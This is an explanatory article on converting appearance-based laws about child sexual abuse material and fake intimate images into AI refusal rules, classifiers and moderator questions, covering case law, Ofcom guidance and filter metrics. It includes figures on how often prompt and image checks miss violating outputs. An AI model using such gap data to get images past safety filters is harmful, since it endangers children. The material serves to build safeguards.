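# Turning legal tests of how content appears into AI refusal rules and filters

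## Tests of appearance, and where an AI system applies them

Some laws about images depend on how a picture looks to the person viewing it. One definition in US federal law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is based on what "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude". The US Take It Down Act covers fake intimate images of identifiable people that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. These appearance-based tests concern the impression a picture makes on a reasonable viewer, meaning the ordinary person whose impression counts under the statute, and they apply whatever the picture's origin.

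Companies that run image generators or host users' pictures have to turn a legal test of appearance into a form they can apply at scale. They usually write a refusal policy, which defines the requests a model should decline, and build a filter, a classifier that blocks or flags prompts, uploads or outputs. Both have to substitute for a viewer's judgment of how the content appears.

### Where a picture came from, and how it looks

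A provenance test depends on a picture's history, such as whether a camera recorded a real child or an AI model made the image. These facts exist even when nobody knows them, and a birth certificate or an original camera file could establish them. An appearance-based test depends on what a viewer concludes from the picture, such as whether the person looks under 18 or whether the image would pass as a real photograph.

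A brewery might have a house rule that nobody in its adverts may look under 18. If it hires a 24-year-old actor whom most people would take for 16, the advert breaks the rule, even though the actor's passport proves their real age. A generated figure of an invented person has no date of birth, only an apparent age, which is the age a viewer would give them.

An image can pass a test of realism and still fail a test of camera origin. Boris Eldagsen won a traditional photography competition with an AI image, according to Digital Camera World's *Reverse robot ruse*. The image did not come from a camera, but the judges' decision suggests that it looked real. Miles Astray later did the reverse, entering a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It showed a flamingo he had photographed in Aruba in 2022, which looked almost headless as it scratched its belly. The photograph took third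 place and the People's Vote Award, according to CBS News.

In both contests, viewers knew from the category what sort of picture to expect, so neither was a controlled experiment. A director of the company behind the 1839 Awards said Astray's photo was "just surreal enough to feel like it was created by AI", and the category's AI label must have strengthened that impression. Impressions depend partly on what surrounds a picture, which is a problem for a filter that receives only the image.

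### What matching, watermarks and metadata can establish

The best-established tool against CSAM is hash matching. A hash function turns a file into a number that serves as its fingerprint, and the service looks for that number in a database of fingerprints from known illegal material. Dan Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that assesses such material. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026) reduces the method to one query, "is this number in the database". Perceptual hashing, the technique behind tools such as PhotoDNA, also catches cropped, resized or slightly altered copies.

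A match is strong evidence because somebody at a child protection organisation or a police force has already assessed the original. A newly generated image is not in the database, so the absence of a match does not indicate how the image looks. To address this gap, the *Statement* (2026) published in November by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. It also recommends hash matching for a wider range of services. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the detection duty falls on large platforms, covers only content that users share publicly, and would start in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

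Watermarks and origin metadata fail as tests of appearance for a different reason, which is that they carry information about a file's origin and history rather than how it looks. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, puts an invisible signal into a picture, and finding the signal is evidence that a generator made the picture. The signal is the same whether the picture shows a teapot or a teenager. Content Credentials, the metadata format of the C2PA standard, record statements about when and where a file originated, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Validation establishes that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is on a trusted list. It does not establish that the statements are true or how an ordinary person would perceive the picture.

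The operator of an image generator has little use for provenance tools when judging its own output, because it already knows that its model made the image. It doesn't know how the image will look to a viewer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public document about the safety of that image generator, reflects this division by covering C2PA metadata and SynthID in their own section, apart from the checks that decide whether a user sees an image. Provenance tools are useful for uploads, where a hash match can stop a known file, and where a law has a separate element (one of the conditions a legal test requires) about a real person or a real photograph.

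### Five places to act

Suppose the brewery's marketing staff use an image generator with the house rule built in, and someone types "friends in their twenties toasting at a barbecue". The system can first apply the rule to the prompt. This check can block a request for teenagers drinking beer, but it can't catch a barbecue picture in which one of the friends looks 15, because the picture hasn't been generated yet.

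Next, the model itself may decline. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation distinguishes this refusal from filtering. When a filter blocks a prompt, the system returns a blocked reason; when it blocks an image, it returns a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY. A refusal usually arrives as a sentence of text with the code STOP, which also marks an ordinary finished answer, so counting only blocks undercounts the requests the system turned away. The model can also change a request instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained that system's "thinking" mode to transform a bad request into a safe one, so the user gets a different picture from the one they asked for.

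Third, an AI system can apply the test to an uploaded picture. A staff member might upload a portrait and ask the generator to put a beer in the person's hand. The portrait and the request are each harmless alone, but together they may break the rule, depending on how old the person looks. For this reason, OpenAI's newer system analyses input images and prompts together.

The output is the first point at which anyone can apply an appearance-based test to the picture the user would receive. Google has separate codes for the prompt and the output in both its "child" and "celebrity" categories. It defines the celebrity category by a "photorealistic representation", which describes how a picture looks.

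The last stage is human review of what the filter flags or what users report. This brings in a real viewer, but one with little freedom. *CoPE* (2025), a paper presenting a small language model for labelling content, says that on large platforms, frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and machine learning models make the vast majority of decisions, while teams that can weigh an edge case properly handle only a tiny fraction. The frontline reviewer applies a written code, which may not give the same answer as an ordinary person looking at the picture.

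OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 give some idea of how much its prompt check and image check each contribute. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke policy. The image check caught 598 of those (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%), and 27 got past both. Sexton compares stacked safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others, and these results roughly fit that description. If the two checks had missed images independently, about 20 would have got past both, so they may miss the same images slightly more often than chance would predict.

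In thinking mode the prompt check did much worse, catching only 222 of 464 violating images (47.8%). This may be because the model had already made the blatant requests safe, so the remaining violations came from prompts that looked milder. If so, prompt checks may be especially unreliable for appearance-based rules, since an innocent prompt can easily produce a picture that breaks the rule.

How much the filters block also varies by subject. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, 87.7% of the test prompts aimed at hateful content produced a safe picture. For sexual content, only 10.4% did, and the safety system blocked another 89.1%. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for higher-risk categories related to minors, but neither card gives a figure for apparent age.

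### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter's classifier gives each item a score, say from 0 to 1, for how strongly it resembles the forbidden kind. The filter acts on items that score above a set threshold. Each result falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the item is of the forbidden kind and whether the filter acted on it. Suppose the brewery's generator makes 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show someone who looks under 18.

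| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks under 18 (violating) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nobody looks under 18 (acceptable) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are violating, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The other three measures match the definitions that Ofcom gives in its glossary for detection tools:

- Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
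- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly violating: 90 of 135, or 67%.

People often mix up the last two. In this table the false positive rate is 5%, but a third of the flags are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, also makes the filter look better than it is. It is 94.5% here, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 90%.

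Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but lets more violating pictures through. At a stricter setting, the same filter might catch 70 of the violating pictures and wrongly flag only 9 acceptable ones. Recall drops to 70%, the false positive rate drops to 1%, and precision rises to 89%. If violating pictures became much rarer while the filter stayed the same, precision would fall, sometimes drastically, which matters a great deal when choosing a threshold for real traffic.

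Published figures rarely include all of these numbers. Both OpenAI cards report how many bad images got through, but on test sets the company built from adversarial prompts, so the base rate differs greatly from that of ordinary use. Neither gives a false positive rate for the safety system as a whole, so a reader can't tell how many acceptable images it blocked. By contrast, the false positive rate is the one mandatory metric in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), which sets out sample audit questions for makers of tools that detect terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September, following Ofcom's advice.

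A reported false positive rate depends on which acceptable items were in the test. The brewery's filter would have a very low rate if those items were all photographs of pensioners. In a December 2024 consultation, Ofcom proposed adding "near-neighbours" to test sets. These are items that share distinctive features with the target but don't belong to it, which for the brewery would be photographs of people who look 19 or 20. The consultation also noted that testing is unusually difficult in this field because much of the illegal material is illegal to hold without a specific legal defence. Ofcom's final advice left independent performance testing out of the scheme.

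### The labels are judgments too

Somebody had to decide which 100 pictures went into the top row of that table. If the rule had been "is under 18", a date of birth could have decided each case, but no document can establish that someone "looks under 18". The true answer is whatever the reasonable viewer would conclude, and the only way to find out is to ask some viewers, who will not all agree. The sorting of the pictures therefore contains some error, which carries into every measure above.

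People can disagree a lot even about labels that sound easy. In *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of social media posts, two of the researchers marked 200 posts as safe for work or not, a task the paper calls comparatively straightforward. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each of them marked about half the posts unsafe, they disagreed on roughly 35 of the 200. On a vaguer label, whether a post was comprehensible, three raters were unanimous on only 133 of 200 posts, and many of the classifier's errors were on posts the raters had disagreed about.

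Excluding items that people label differently from a test can raise a filter's score without improving the filter. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of image-and-text models on social media content and kept the individual human labels. Larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. Disputed items matter most for an appearance-based rule, because clear cases, such as a picture of an obvious 50-year-old, don't need a filter.

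Small labeling errors can greatly distort a filter's measured recall. Suppose the true answer for each of the 1,000 pictures is the majority view of a very large panel, and a single reviewer labels the test set, disagreeing with the panel on 5% of the violating pictures and 5% of the acceptable ones. The reviewer marks 95 of the 100 violating pictures as violating, along with 45 of the 900 acceptable ones, for a total of 140. A perfect filter, which always agrees with the panel, flags all 100 violating pictures, but only 95 of them are among the reviewer's 140, so its measured recall is 68%. A filter that copied every one of the reviewer's decisions would score 100% and be wrong about 50 pictures. The second case is plausible because, as *CoPE* explains, platforms train their models to predict what their frontline reviewers would decide.

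In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the label "violating" came from the consensus of 10 judgments by one automated grader. Repeating the judgment reduces the effect of the grader's inconsistency, but if the grader tends to mistake young faces for older ones, it will probably do so in most of the ten. Strictly speaking, the 96.1% recall therefore measures agreement with that grader, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors.

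Under Ofcom's sample audit questions, developers get full marks only if a diverse group of moderators has repeatedly checked their labels. The questions also call for comparing the tool's outputs with expert human judgment, especially in complex cases. This adds a second standard, but experts are an odd choice for a test about an ordinary person, because someone who estimates ages for a living may notice things in a face that the reasonable viewer would miss.

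## Reading the statute: whose impression, of what, and how strong

The brewery's house rule, that nobody in its adverts may look under 18, is too vague to build a filter on. It doesn't specify whose impression counts. The viewer could be a regular at the bar or a retired headteacher with forty years' practice at guessing ages. It also doesn't specify how strong the impression must be. One viewer might be sure that someone is 15, while another merely can't rule it out. Nor does it specify whether to consider context, such as a caption reading "Our head brewer turns 30", which would change most people's estimate of the person's age.

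Statutes have similar gaps. A builder can find them by splitting the text into its elements and asking of each who the viewer is, what must appear, how strongly it must appear, and what context the viewer may use.

### Two US provisions

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, contains the definition behind the main federal offences on CSAM, for which the statute still uses the term "child pornography". Paragraph 8(A) is a provenance test, met when a real minor took part in making the image. Paragraph 8(C) covers images that someone has altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexual conduct. Paragraph 8(B) is the appearance-based test, and it has three elements:

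- The item is a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct, on a somewhat narrower list of acts than the one for images of real minors.
- It is a digital, computer or computer-generated image.
- It "is, or is indistinguishable from," an image of a minor engaging in that conduct.

A minor is anyone under 18. Paragraph 11 defines a depiction as "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person viewing it "would conclude that the depiction is of an actual minor" engaged in the conduct. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

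The viewer is an ordinary person with no training in age estimation or image forensics. "Would conclude" is a fairly demanding standard, since a viewer who only wonders whether someone is 17 hasn't concluded anything. But it includes no numerical threshold, so it's unclear what to do when 60 viewers in 100 reach the conclusion. "Viewing the depiction" suggests that the viewer judges the picture alone, without its caption, filename or prompt.

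The viewer has to conclude that the picture shows an *actual minor*, so the person must seem both under 18 and real. A lifelike picture of someone who looks 25 doesn't meet this test, and neither does an obvious video-game character who looks 10. Measuring the two impressions separately can mislead. Suppose the brewery shows a generated portrait to 100 people, of whom 70 take the person for under 18 and 70 take the picture for a real photograph. Anywhere from 40 to 70 people could have done both, so a majority may or may not have seen an actual minor. The brewery has to ask each viewer both questions and count the overlap.

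Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, applies to "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, and the minor doesn't have to exist. The first of its two branches covers an obscene image that depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers an image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in one of a shorter list of graphic acts and that lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

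Neither branch specifies whose judgment determines whether the figure is a minor. An invented person has no birth record, so "depicts a minor" must depend on how the figure looks, what any accompanying text says about it, or both. The section doesn't specify which. It is sensible for a builder to borrow the "ordinary person" from section 2256, but the section doesn't require it.

### The UK's "impression", and where it stops

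Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". The law treats it as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the "predominant impression" even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. A defendant therefore can't avoid liability by pointing to one adult feature in a figure that otherwise looks 12.

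UK law treats the two impressions that US law combines as separate elements. The image must appear to be a photograph, and the person must appear to be a child. On the brewery's panel, 70 of 100 viewers would find each UK element met, while possibly only 40 would find the single US element met. Section 7 does not specify a viewer, so at trial the impression that counts is the magistrates' or the jury's.

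The first element now covers more images than it once did, though its wording hasn't changed. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, an article on English law, traces the pseudo-photograph to 1994 amendments, when the typical case was a spliced or retouched photograph. Courts have held that an image that is obviously not a photograph can't qualify, and for years most computer-generated pictures looked like renderings. The article concludes that recent deepfakes probably meet the standard.

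The impression rule applies to pseudo-photographs but not to photographs. For a camera photograph, "child" means a person who really is under 18. A photographer's portrait of the brewery's 24-year-old actor therefore doesn't show a child under the Act, however young the actor looks, but a generated portrait with the same face could. This distinction is manageable for the operator of an image generator, because everything its model makes from scratch is a pseudo-photograph. Filtering uploads is harder, because the operator has to know how a picture was made before it can tell whether the law's test is one of appearance.

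In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords tried to close that gap with an amendment. It would have extended section 1 to anyone "who appears to be or is implied to be a child" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The word "implied" would also have allowed context, such as a title or a costume, to count.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has a separate offence covering adults who pretend to be younger. Since 6 November 2026, according to the law firm JD Spicer Zeb, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish certain pornographic images in which a reasonable person would think that someone is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The people shown must also look real. Unusually, the Act specifies that the reasonable person takes account of any sound or information associated with the image. In a possession case this means material the defendant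 also possesses, and in a publication case it means whatever the defendant published with the image. Pretence doesn't count if it is fanciful that the person really is under 16. A filter that receives only pixels can't apply this test, because whether an image meets it may depend on the title.

Context can work in the other direction in an older offence, possession of extreme pornography under section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* (2008). The offence covers pornographic images that portray certain acts "in an explicit and realistic way", where a reasonable person would think the people shown were real. An image is pornographic if one must reasonably assume it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. If a defendant holds an image as part of a series, the series can provide context, so an image that would be pornographic on its own may not be when it is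 part of a larger narrative. The Act also exempts recordings of officially classified films, but not clips or stills that someone has evidently extracted for sexual arousal, so a frame that is lawful within a film can be unlawful on its own.

### "Indecent" and "obscene"

Each offence also has an element about sexual content, so a picture of a child eating an ice cream meets every age test above but breaks no law. These elements vary as much as the age tests do.

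Section 2256 relies mainly on a list of acts. That suits a classifier fairly well, because people can usually agree whether a picture shows a listed act. One entry, "lascivious exhibition", requires more judgment, so reviewers are likely to disagree about it more often.

UK law has no list of what counts as "indecent" and instead asks whether the material offends contemporary standards of decency. English judges have put indecency at the milder end of a scale, with obscenity at the other. In the leading case, *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a photographer's motive has no bearing on whether the photograph is indecent. That helps a filter, which can't detect motives. The changing standard is less helpful, because labels that reviewers gave ten years ago may no longer match what a jury would decide.

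Obscenity in the United States follows the three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). All three parts must be met:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work depicts sexual conduct "in a patently offensive way", and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
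3. The work as a whole "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

Part one of the test depends on how the average person in a community would see the work. Part three depends on how a reasonable person would see it, and the Supreme Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that this standard does not vary by community. Both parts consider the work as a whole. A filter that receives one illustration can't determine whether it comes from a serious novel, and a company with one global threshold can't follow the standards of the particular community a jury would come from.

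Section 1466A's first branch takes in the full Miller test. The second takes only part three, leaving out prurience and patent offensiveness.

### The wordings side by side

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse uses the phrase "appearing to be a child" but doesn't specify who must have that impression or how certain they must be. The directive binds member states, which then write their own offences, and it lets them exempt material if the person who looked like a child was actually 18 or older. A filter for the EU therefore has to follow national statutes, some of which may depend on the actual age of the person depicted, not only on how old they look.

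Australia's federal Criminal Code covers a person, or a representation of a person, who is or appears to be under 18. For much of this material, the sexual-content element is whether reasonable persons would regard the depiction as offensive in all the circumstances, a test that allows about as much consideration of context as a statute can.

| Provision | Viewer | What must appear | How strongly | Context |
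|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 2256(8)(B) and (11) | Ordinary person | An actual minor in sexually explicit conduct | Viewer "would conclude" it | The depiction alone |
| US, section 1466A, first branch | None stated for age | A minor in sexually explicit conduct | Image "depicts" it | Whole work, for obscenity |
| US, section 1466A, second branch | None stated | A minor in certain graphic acts | "Is, or appears to be" | None stated for age |
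| UK, 1978 Act, section 7 | None stated | A photograph, and a child | "Appears to be" a photograph; "impression" or "predominant impression" of a child | None stated |
| UK, extreme pornography | Reasonable person | Real people in certain acts | Viewer "would think" so | Series of images, on whether it is pornographic |
| England and Wales, 2026 offence | Reasonable person | Real people, one of them under 16 or pretending to be | Viewer "would think" so | Associated sound and information |
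| EU, 2011 directive | None stated | A child | "Appearing to be" | None stated |
| Australia, Criminal Code | Reasonable persons, for offensiveness | A person under 18 | "Is, or appears to be" | All the circumstances, for offensiveness |

Seven of the eight tests in the table involve a person's age, and five of those seven don't say who judges that age. The strength column is the hardest to turn into a threshold, and none of the eight tests gives a percentage. "Would conclude" sounds stronger than "appears to be", and US constitutional law gives a reason to take the difference seriously.

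### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it held that governments may ban sexual images of real children whether or not the images are obscene. Its main reasons were that such images are a lasting record of a child's abuse and that selling them pays for more abuse. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession of those images even at home, to destroy the market for them.

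Both of the rulings on real children depend on how the material was made. Congress moved away from that approach in 1996, when it extended the federal definition to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A second new clause covered material promoted in a way that conveyed "the impression" that it showed a minor.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down both clauses. The "appears to be" wording couldn't stand as a ban on obscenity, because it left out the Miller test. It couldn't stand on *Ferber* either, because making the images had harmed no child. The government offered four further arguments:

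- Abusers could use virtual images to groom children. The Court replied that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because it may fall into children's hands.
- The images encourage abusers. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- They sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought this implausible, since a producer who could sell harmless substitutes would hardly risk prosecution by abusing children.
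- They make real images harder to prosecute, because a defendant can say the picture is fake. "Protected speech does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter," the Court answered, the latter being unlawful speech.

That last answer directly limits appearance-based tests, because in US law an image isn't illegal merely because it resembles an illegal one. Nobody in the case had challenged the clause on altered pictures of identifiable minors, and the Court did not rule on it, remarking that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

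Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable", adding the ordinary person and the exclusion for drawings, deleting the clause about promotion, and enacting section 1466A with its link to obscenity. The new definition is much narrower, since a painting or an unconvincing rendering no longer qualifies, but it still doesn't require a real child. Congress partly made up for this in section 2252A, which gives a defendant charged with possession or distribution a defence if they prove that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. That defence isn't available for altered pictures of identifiable minors.

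The 2003 law also made it an offence to offer or request such material, and the Supreme Court upheld that provision in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The offence depends on what a person communicates, so someone who advertises a file as real CSAM can be guilty even if the file is a harmless picture. A filter therefore has to detect this offence from the text, and an image classifier does not help.

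### What *Anderegg* protects

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accuse Steven Anderegg of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop to make photorealistic sexual images of children, and of sending such images to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee (2026) wrote *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* for a unanimous panel of three.

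The government narrowed the case by conceding that the images showed no actual child and that the possession charge rested solely on Anderegg's having them at home. It then tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that the laptop and the software had crossed state lines, but the judges noted that the same must have been true of Stanley's film reels. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges answered that the decision's reasoning depended on the home, not the content.

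A compelling reason could still override *Stanley*, as one had in *Osborne*. The government offered the same four reasons that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The 2002 opinion had left room for proof of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government merely restated its old case, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A US Sentencing Commission study had found that 43.9% of possession offenders engaged in other aggravating conduct before or during the offence, but an earlier Commission report had concluded that viewing such images doesn't cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences.

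The ruling therefore protects only the possession, at home, of obscene images that depict no actual child. A person can still be charged with production, distribution or transfer to a minor. Because generating an image counts as producing it, the ruling does little to protect someone who makes such images for private use. Prosecutors do bring production charges. The Department of Justice reports that in June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man of using an AI image website to make obscene images and of receiving CSAM that showed real children.

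The ruling gives an image service no reason to loosen its filter. A company that generates pictures and sends them to customers is producing and distributing them, and its servers are not a home. The advocacy group PACT summarized the holding in a headline, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* is constitutionally protected, and someone who reads only the headline could miss how much remains criminal.

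*Anderegg* may matter more to the "indistinguishable" definition, although the case wasn't about it. The panel read the 2002 decision to mean that images can't be criminalised if they involve no actual children and aren't obscene. On that reading, section 2256(8)(B) is open to challenge whenever the child is wholly invented and the image isn't obscene. The second branch of section 1466A has a similar weakness, since it keeps the phrase "appears to be" and only one part of the Miller test. These provisions still aren't safe to ignore, but their weaknesses are good reasons to record which element each flagged image met, so that a change in the law on one element doesn't mean relabelling everything.

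The judges were uneasy about their own result. In a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined, Lee wrote that courts would benefit from more guidance from the Supreme Court, partly because the technology has changed. Justice Thomas had warned in 2002 that the government might one day be unable to prove that any image was real, and some experts think that has now happened. Lee also noted, as the government had not, that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If generators depend on real abuse images, demand for synthetic pictures could increase demand for real ones, and the Court's assumption that substitutes would drive out the originals would be wrong. This is the most promising of the new arguments because it is based on harm to real children. It still needs evidence, since finding such images in a dataset doesn't show that anybody made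 new ones to meet demand.

In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law for generative AI. The government ordinarily had 90 days, until 23 November 2026, to petition that court, though a request for rehearing or an extension would have moved the deadline. Companies should check the docket before basing a policy on the ruling.

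### What a filter cannot see

The elements so far concern the picture or the words around it, but criminal offences also have elements and defences that concern the person holding it. Section 1466A applies only to someone who acts "knowingly". In the English case *Regina v Hashim Hussain* (National Archives), the defence argued that no evidence proved the defendant knew or suspected that two people were under 18. The trial judge rejected the argument and let the case continue. How old someone looks can be evidence of what a defendant must have realised, but a classifier's score does not measure what the defendant knew.

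Because of defences, two people can hold identical files and only one of them be guilty. In England, someone charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they had a legitimate reason, if they hadn't seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or if it arrived unrequested and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Section 1466A has a defence for a person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. For most kinds of extreme pornography, someone who took part in the acts shown can defend a possession charge by proving that nobody suffered non-consensual harm.

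How someone obtained a file can also affect which defences are available. English courts have held since *R v Bowden* that downloading an image counts as "making" it, a charge to which the possession defences don't apply. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* illustrates the oddity with two men who obtain the same picture, Karl by downloading it and Lee by post. Lee may be able to plead a legitimate reason, but Karl can't unless the prosecutor chooses a different charge.

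Companies will also have to consider what they themselves know or have cause to suspect. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying something "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, and it takes its definition of those images from the existing UK tests. The offence was not yet in force in July 2026. A supplier will have a defence if it proves that it didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. That would be hard to argue if the company's own filter logs showed thousands of flagged outputs that nobody had looked into.

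An image generator can decline a request without deciding whether the user is guilty of anything, so none of this prevents filtering, but it does limit what a flag means. The same picture gets the same score whether it comes from an offender, a police analyst or someone who received it unasked and is trying to report it. A log entry should record which elements of appearance the filter found, and only people who can investigate the rest should call it an offence.

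## Writing the rule: from legal elements to questions a reviewer or model can answer

A reviewer who has a few seconds per picture will struggle to apply a phrase such as "predominant impression", and reviewers who interpret it differently will label the same pictures differently. The usual remedy is to turn each legal element into a question and decide in advance how it is worded, which answers are allowed, what evidence reviewers may consult, and which answer applies when they are unsure.

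The brewery might ask, "Would most adults take anyone in this picture for under 18?" The reviewer can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". They may look at the picture and its caption, but not at the actor's passport, because the house rule is about how old people look. If the answer is "yes" or "can't tell", the marketing staff choose another picture.

Treating "can't tell" as "yes" by default makes the rule wider than the US statute, because a picture that leaves the reviewer unsure doesn't strictly meet the statute's "would conclude" standard. That may be wise, but the person writing the rule should know they are doing it. Recording "can't tell" as a separate answer lets the company change the default later without relabelling anything.

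### Ofcom's worked conversion

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that host users' content to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. The Act defines illegal content through criminal offences, which courts try using witnesses and evidence that moderators don't have. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) turns those offences into steps a moderator can follow.

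For every offence, the provider considers whether there are "reasonable grounds to infer" the prohibited conduct, then the required state of mind, then a defence. The content is illegal if there are grounds to infer the first two but not a defence. For indecent photographs of children, the guidance turns the elements into questions roughly as follows.

| Element | Question for the moderator | Evidence | Default or fixed answer |
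|---|---|---|---|
| "Making" an image | Is the image on the service? | Its presence | Yes, however it got there |
| Photograph or pseudo-photograph | Does it look like a photograph or film? | The image | None stated |
| Indecent | Is it indecent by recognised standards of propriety? | The image | Sexual activity and erotic poses always count |
| Child | Would a reasonable person assume that anyone shown is under 18? | Appearance, captions, comments; in hard cases, account data, age checks and reports | Yes, if a reasonable person would assume it and no hard evidence of age exists |
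| State of mind | Did someone post it? | The post | Yes |
| Defence | Is there very strong evidence of a defence? | Independent confirmation; the user's own statement isn't enough | No defence |

Ofcom gives nearly fixed answers for half of these rows ("making", state of mind and defences) because they hardly ever vary on a public platform. For example, a police analyst who may lawfully hold such an image is unlikely to do so on a social network. The moderator still has to answer the questions about the picture, and Ofcom calls the subject's age the most important of them.

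If the image isn't an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph, the moderator checks it against other offences before clearing it. The next question is whether it is a prohibited image, a UK category that covers drawings and other non-photographic pictures and has extra conditions. If the subject is an adult, the moderator checks the offences on extreme pornography and on sharing intimate images without consent.

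Ofcom treats AI-generated imagery as pseudo-photographs, except for cartoon-like or highly stylised pictures that are "easily distinguishable from a photograph". The question about photographs doesn't settle how to classify a glossy rendering that half its viewers might mistake for a photograph, because it doesn't clearly look like one but isn't easy to tell from one either. A builder has to add a default for such images, and the choice matters because prohibited images must meet extra conditions, which could change the result.

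### How the guidance handles age

The 1978 Act doesn't say who judges how old someone in an image appears to be, but Ofcom specifies "a reasonable person". Although the Act tests appearance only for pseudo-photographs, appearance is also evidence of true age in a camera photograph, so a moderator can start by asking whether a reasonable person would think either kind of image shows a child. This makes it somewhat easier to filter uploads of unknown origin, at least until someone provides proof of the person's age.

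When appearance and captions don't settle the matter, Ofcom lists further grounds for inferring that someone is under 18:

- An age check indicates it.
- The person shown says so in a report or complaint.
- Account information indicates it, unless the person has used the service for more than 18 years.
- Somebody else reports it, unless an age check indicates that the person is an adult or the person has said so in a report or complaint.

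Ofcom deliberately gives more weight to a subject's report that they are under 18, which can establish the point by itself, than to their statement that they are an adult. It lists that statement only as an answer to someone else's report, and doesn't say that it outweighs a childlike appearance. Ofcom also warns that searching account data to work out an age is likely to interfere very significantly with privacy, so a reviewer should check that data only when the picture and caption leave real doubt.

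None of the account evidence helps with an invented person, who has no account and can't file a complaint. For pseudo-photographs, Ofcom also counts as evidence that the picture clearly represents a fictional character who is a child. Suppose the brewery generates a lifelike picture of a famous storybook schoolgirl holding a beer. A viewer who knows the book will see a child, even if the model has made her rather tall. A classifier trained only to estimate ages from faces could miss this, so the rule needs a separate question about whether the picture shows a known child character.

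### A lower standard than a criminal court's

"Reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a British criminal court needs to convict. Ofcom describes the bar for CSAM as "relatively low", but a third party's mere suspicion doesn't meet it. The standard isn't set as a percentage probability.

One reason to accept a lower standard is that the decision itself leads to removal, not a conviction. Ofcom notes that the judgement has no criminal implications for the user. But providers must also report the child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, so a mistaken inference can still bring an innocent person to investigators' attention. A filter that follows the guidance correctly will flag some pictures that no court would convict anyone over, and a company shouldn't count all of those as errors.

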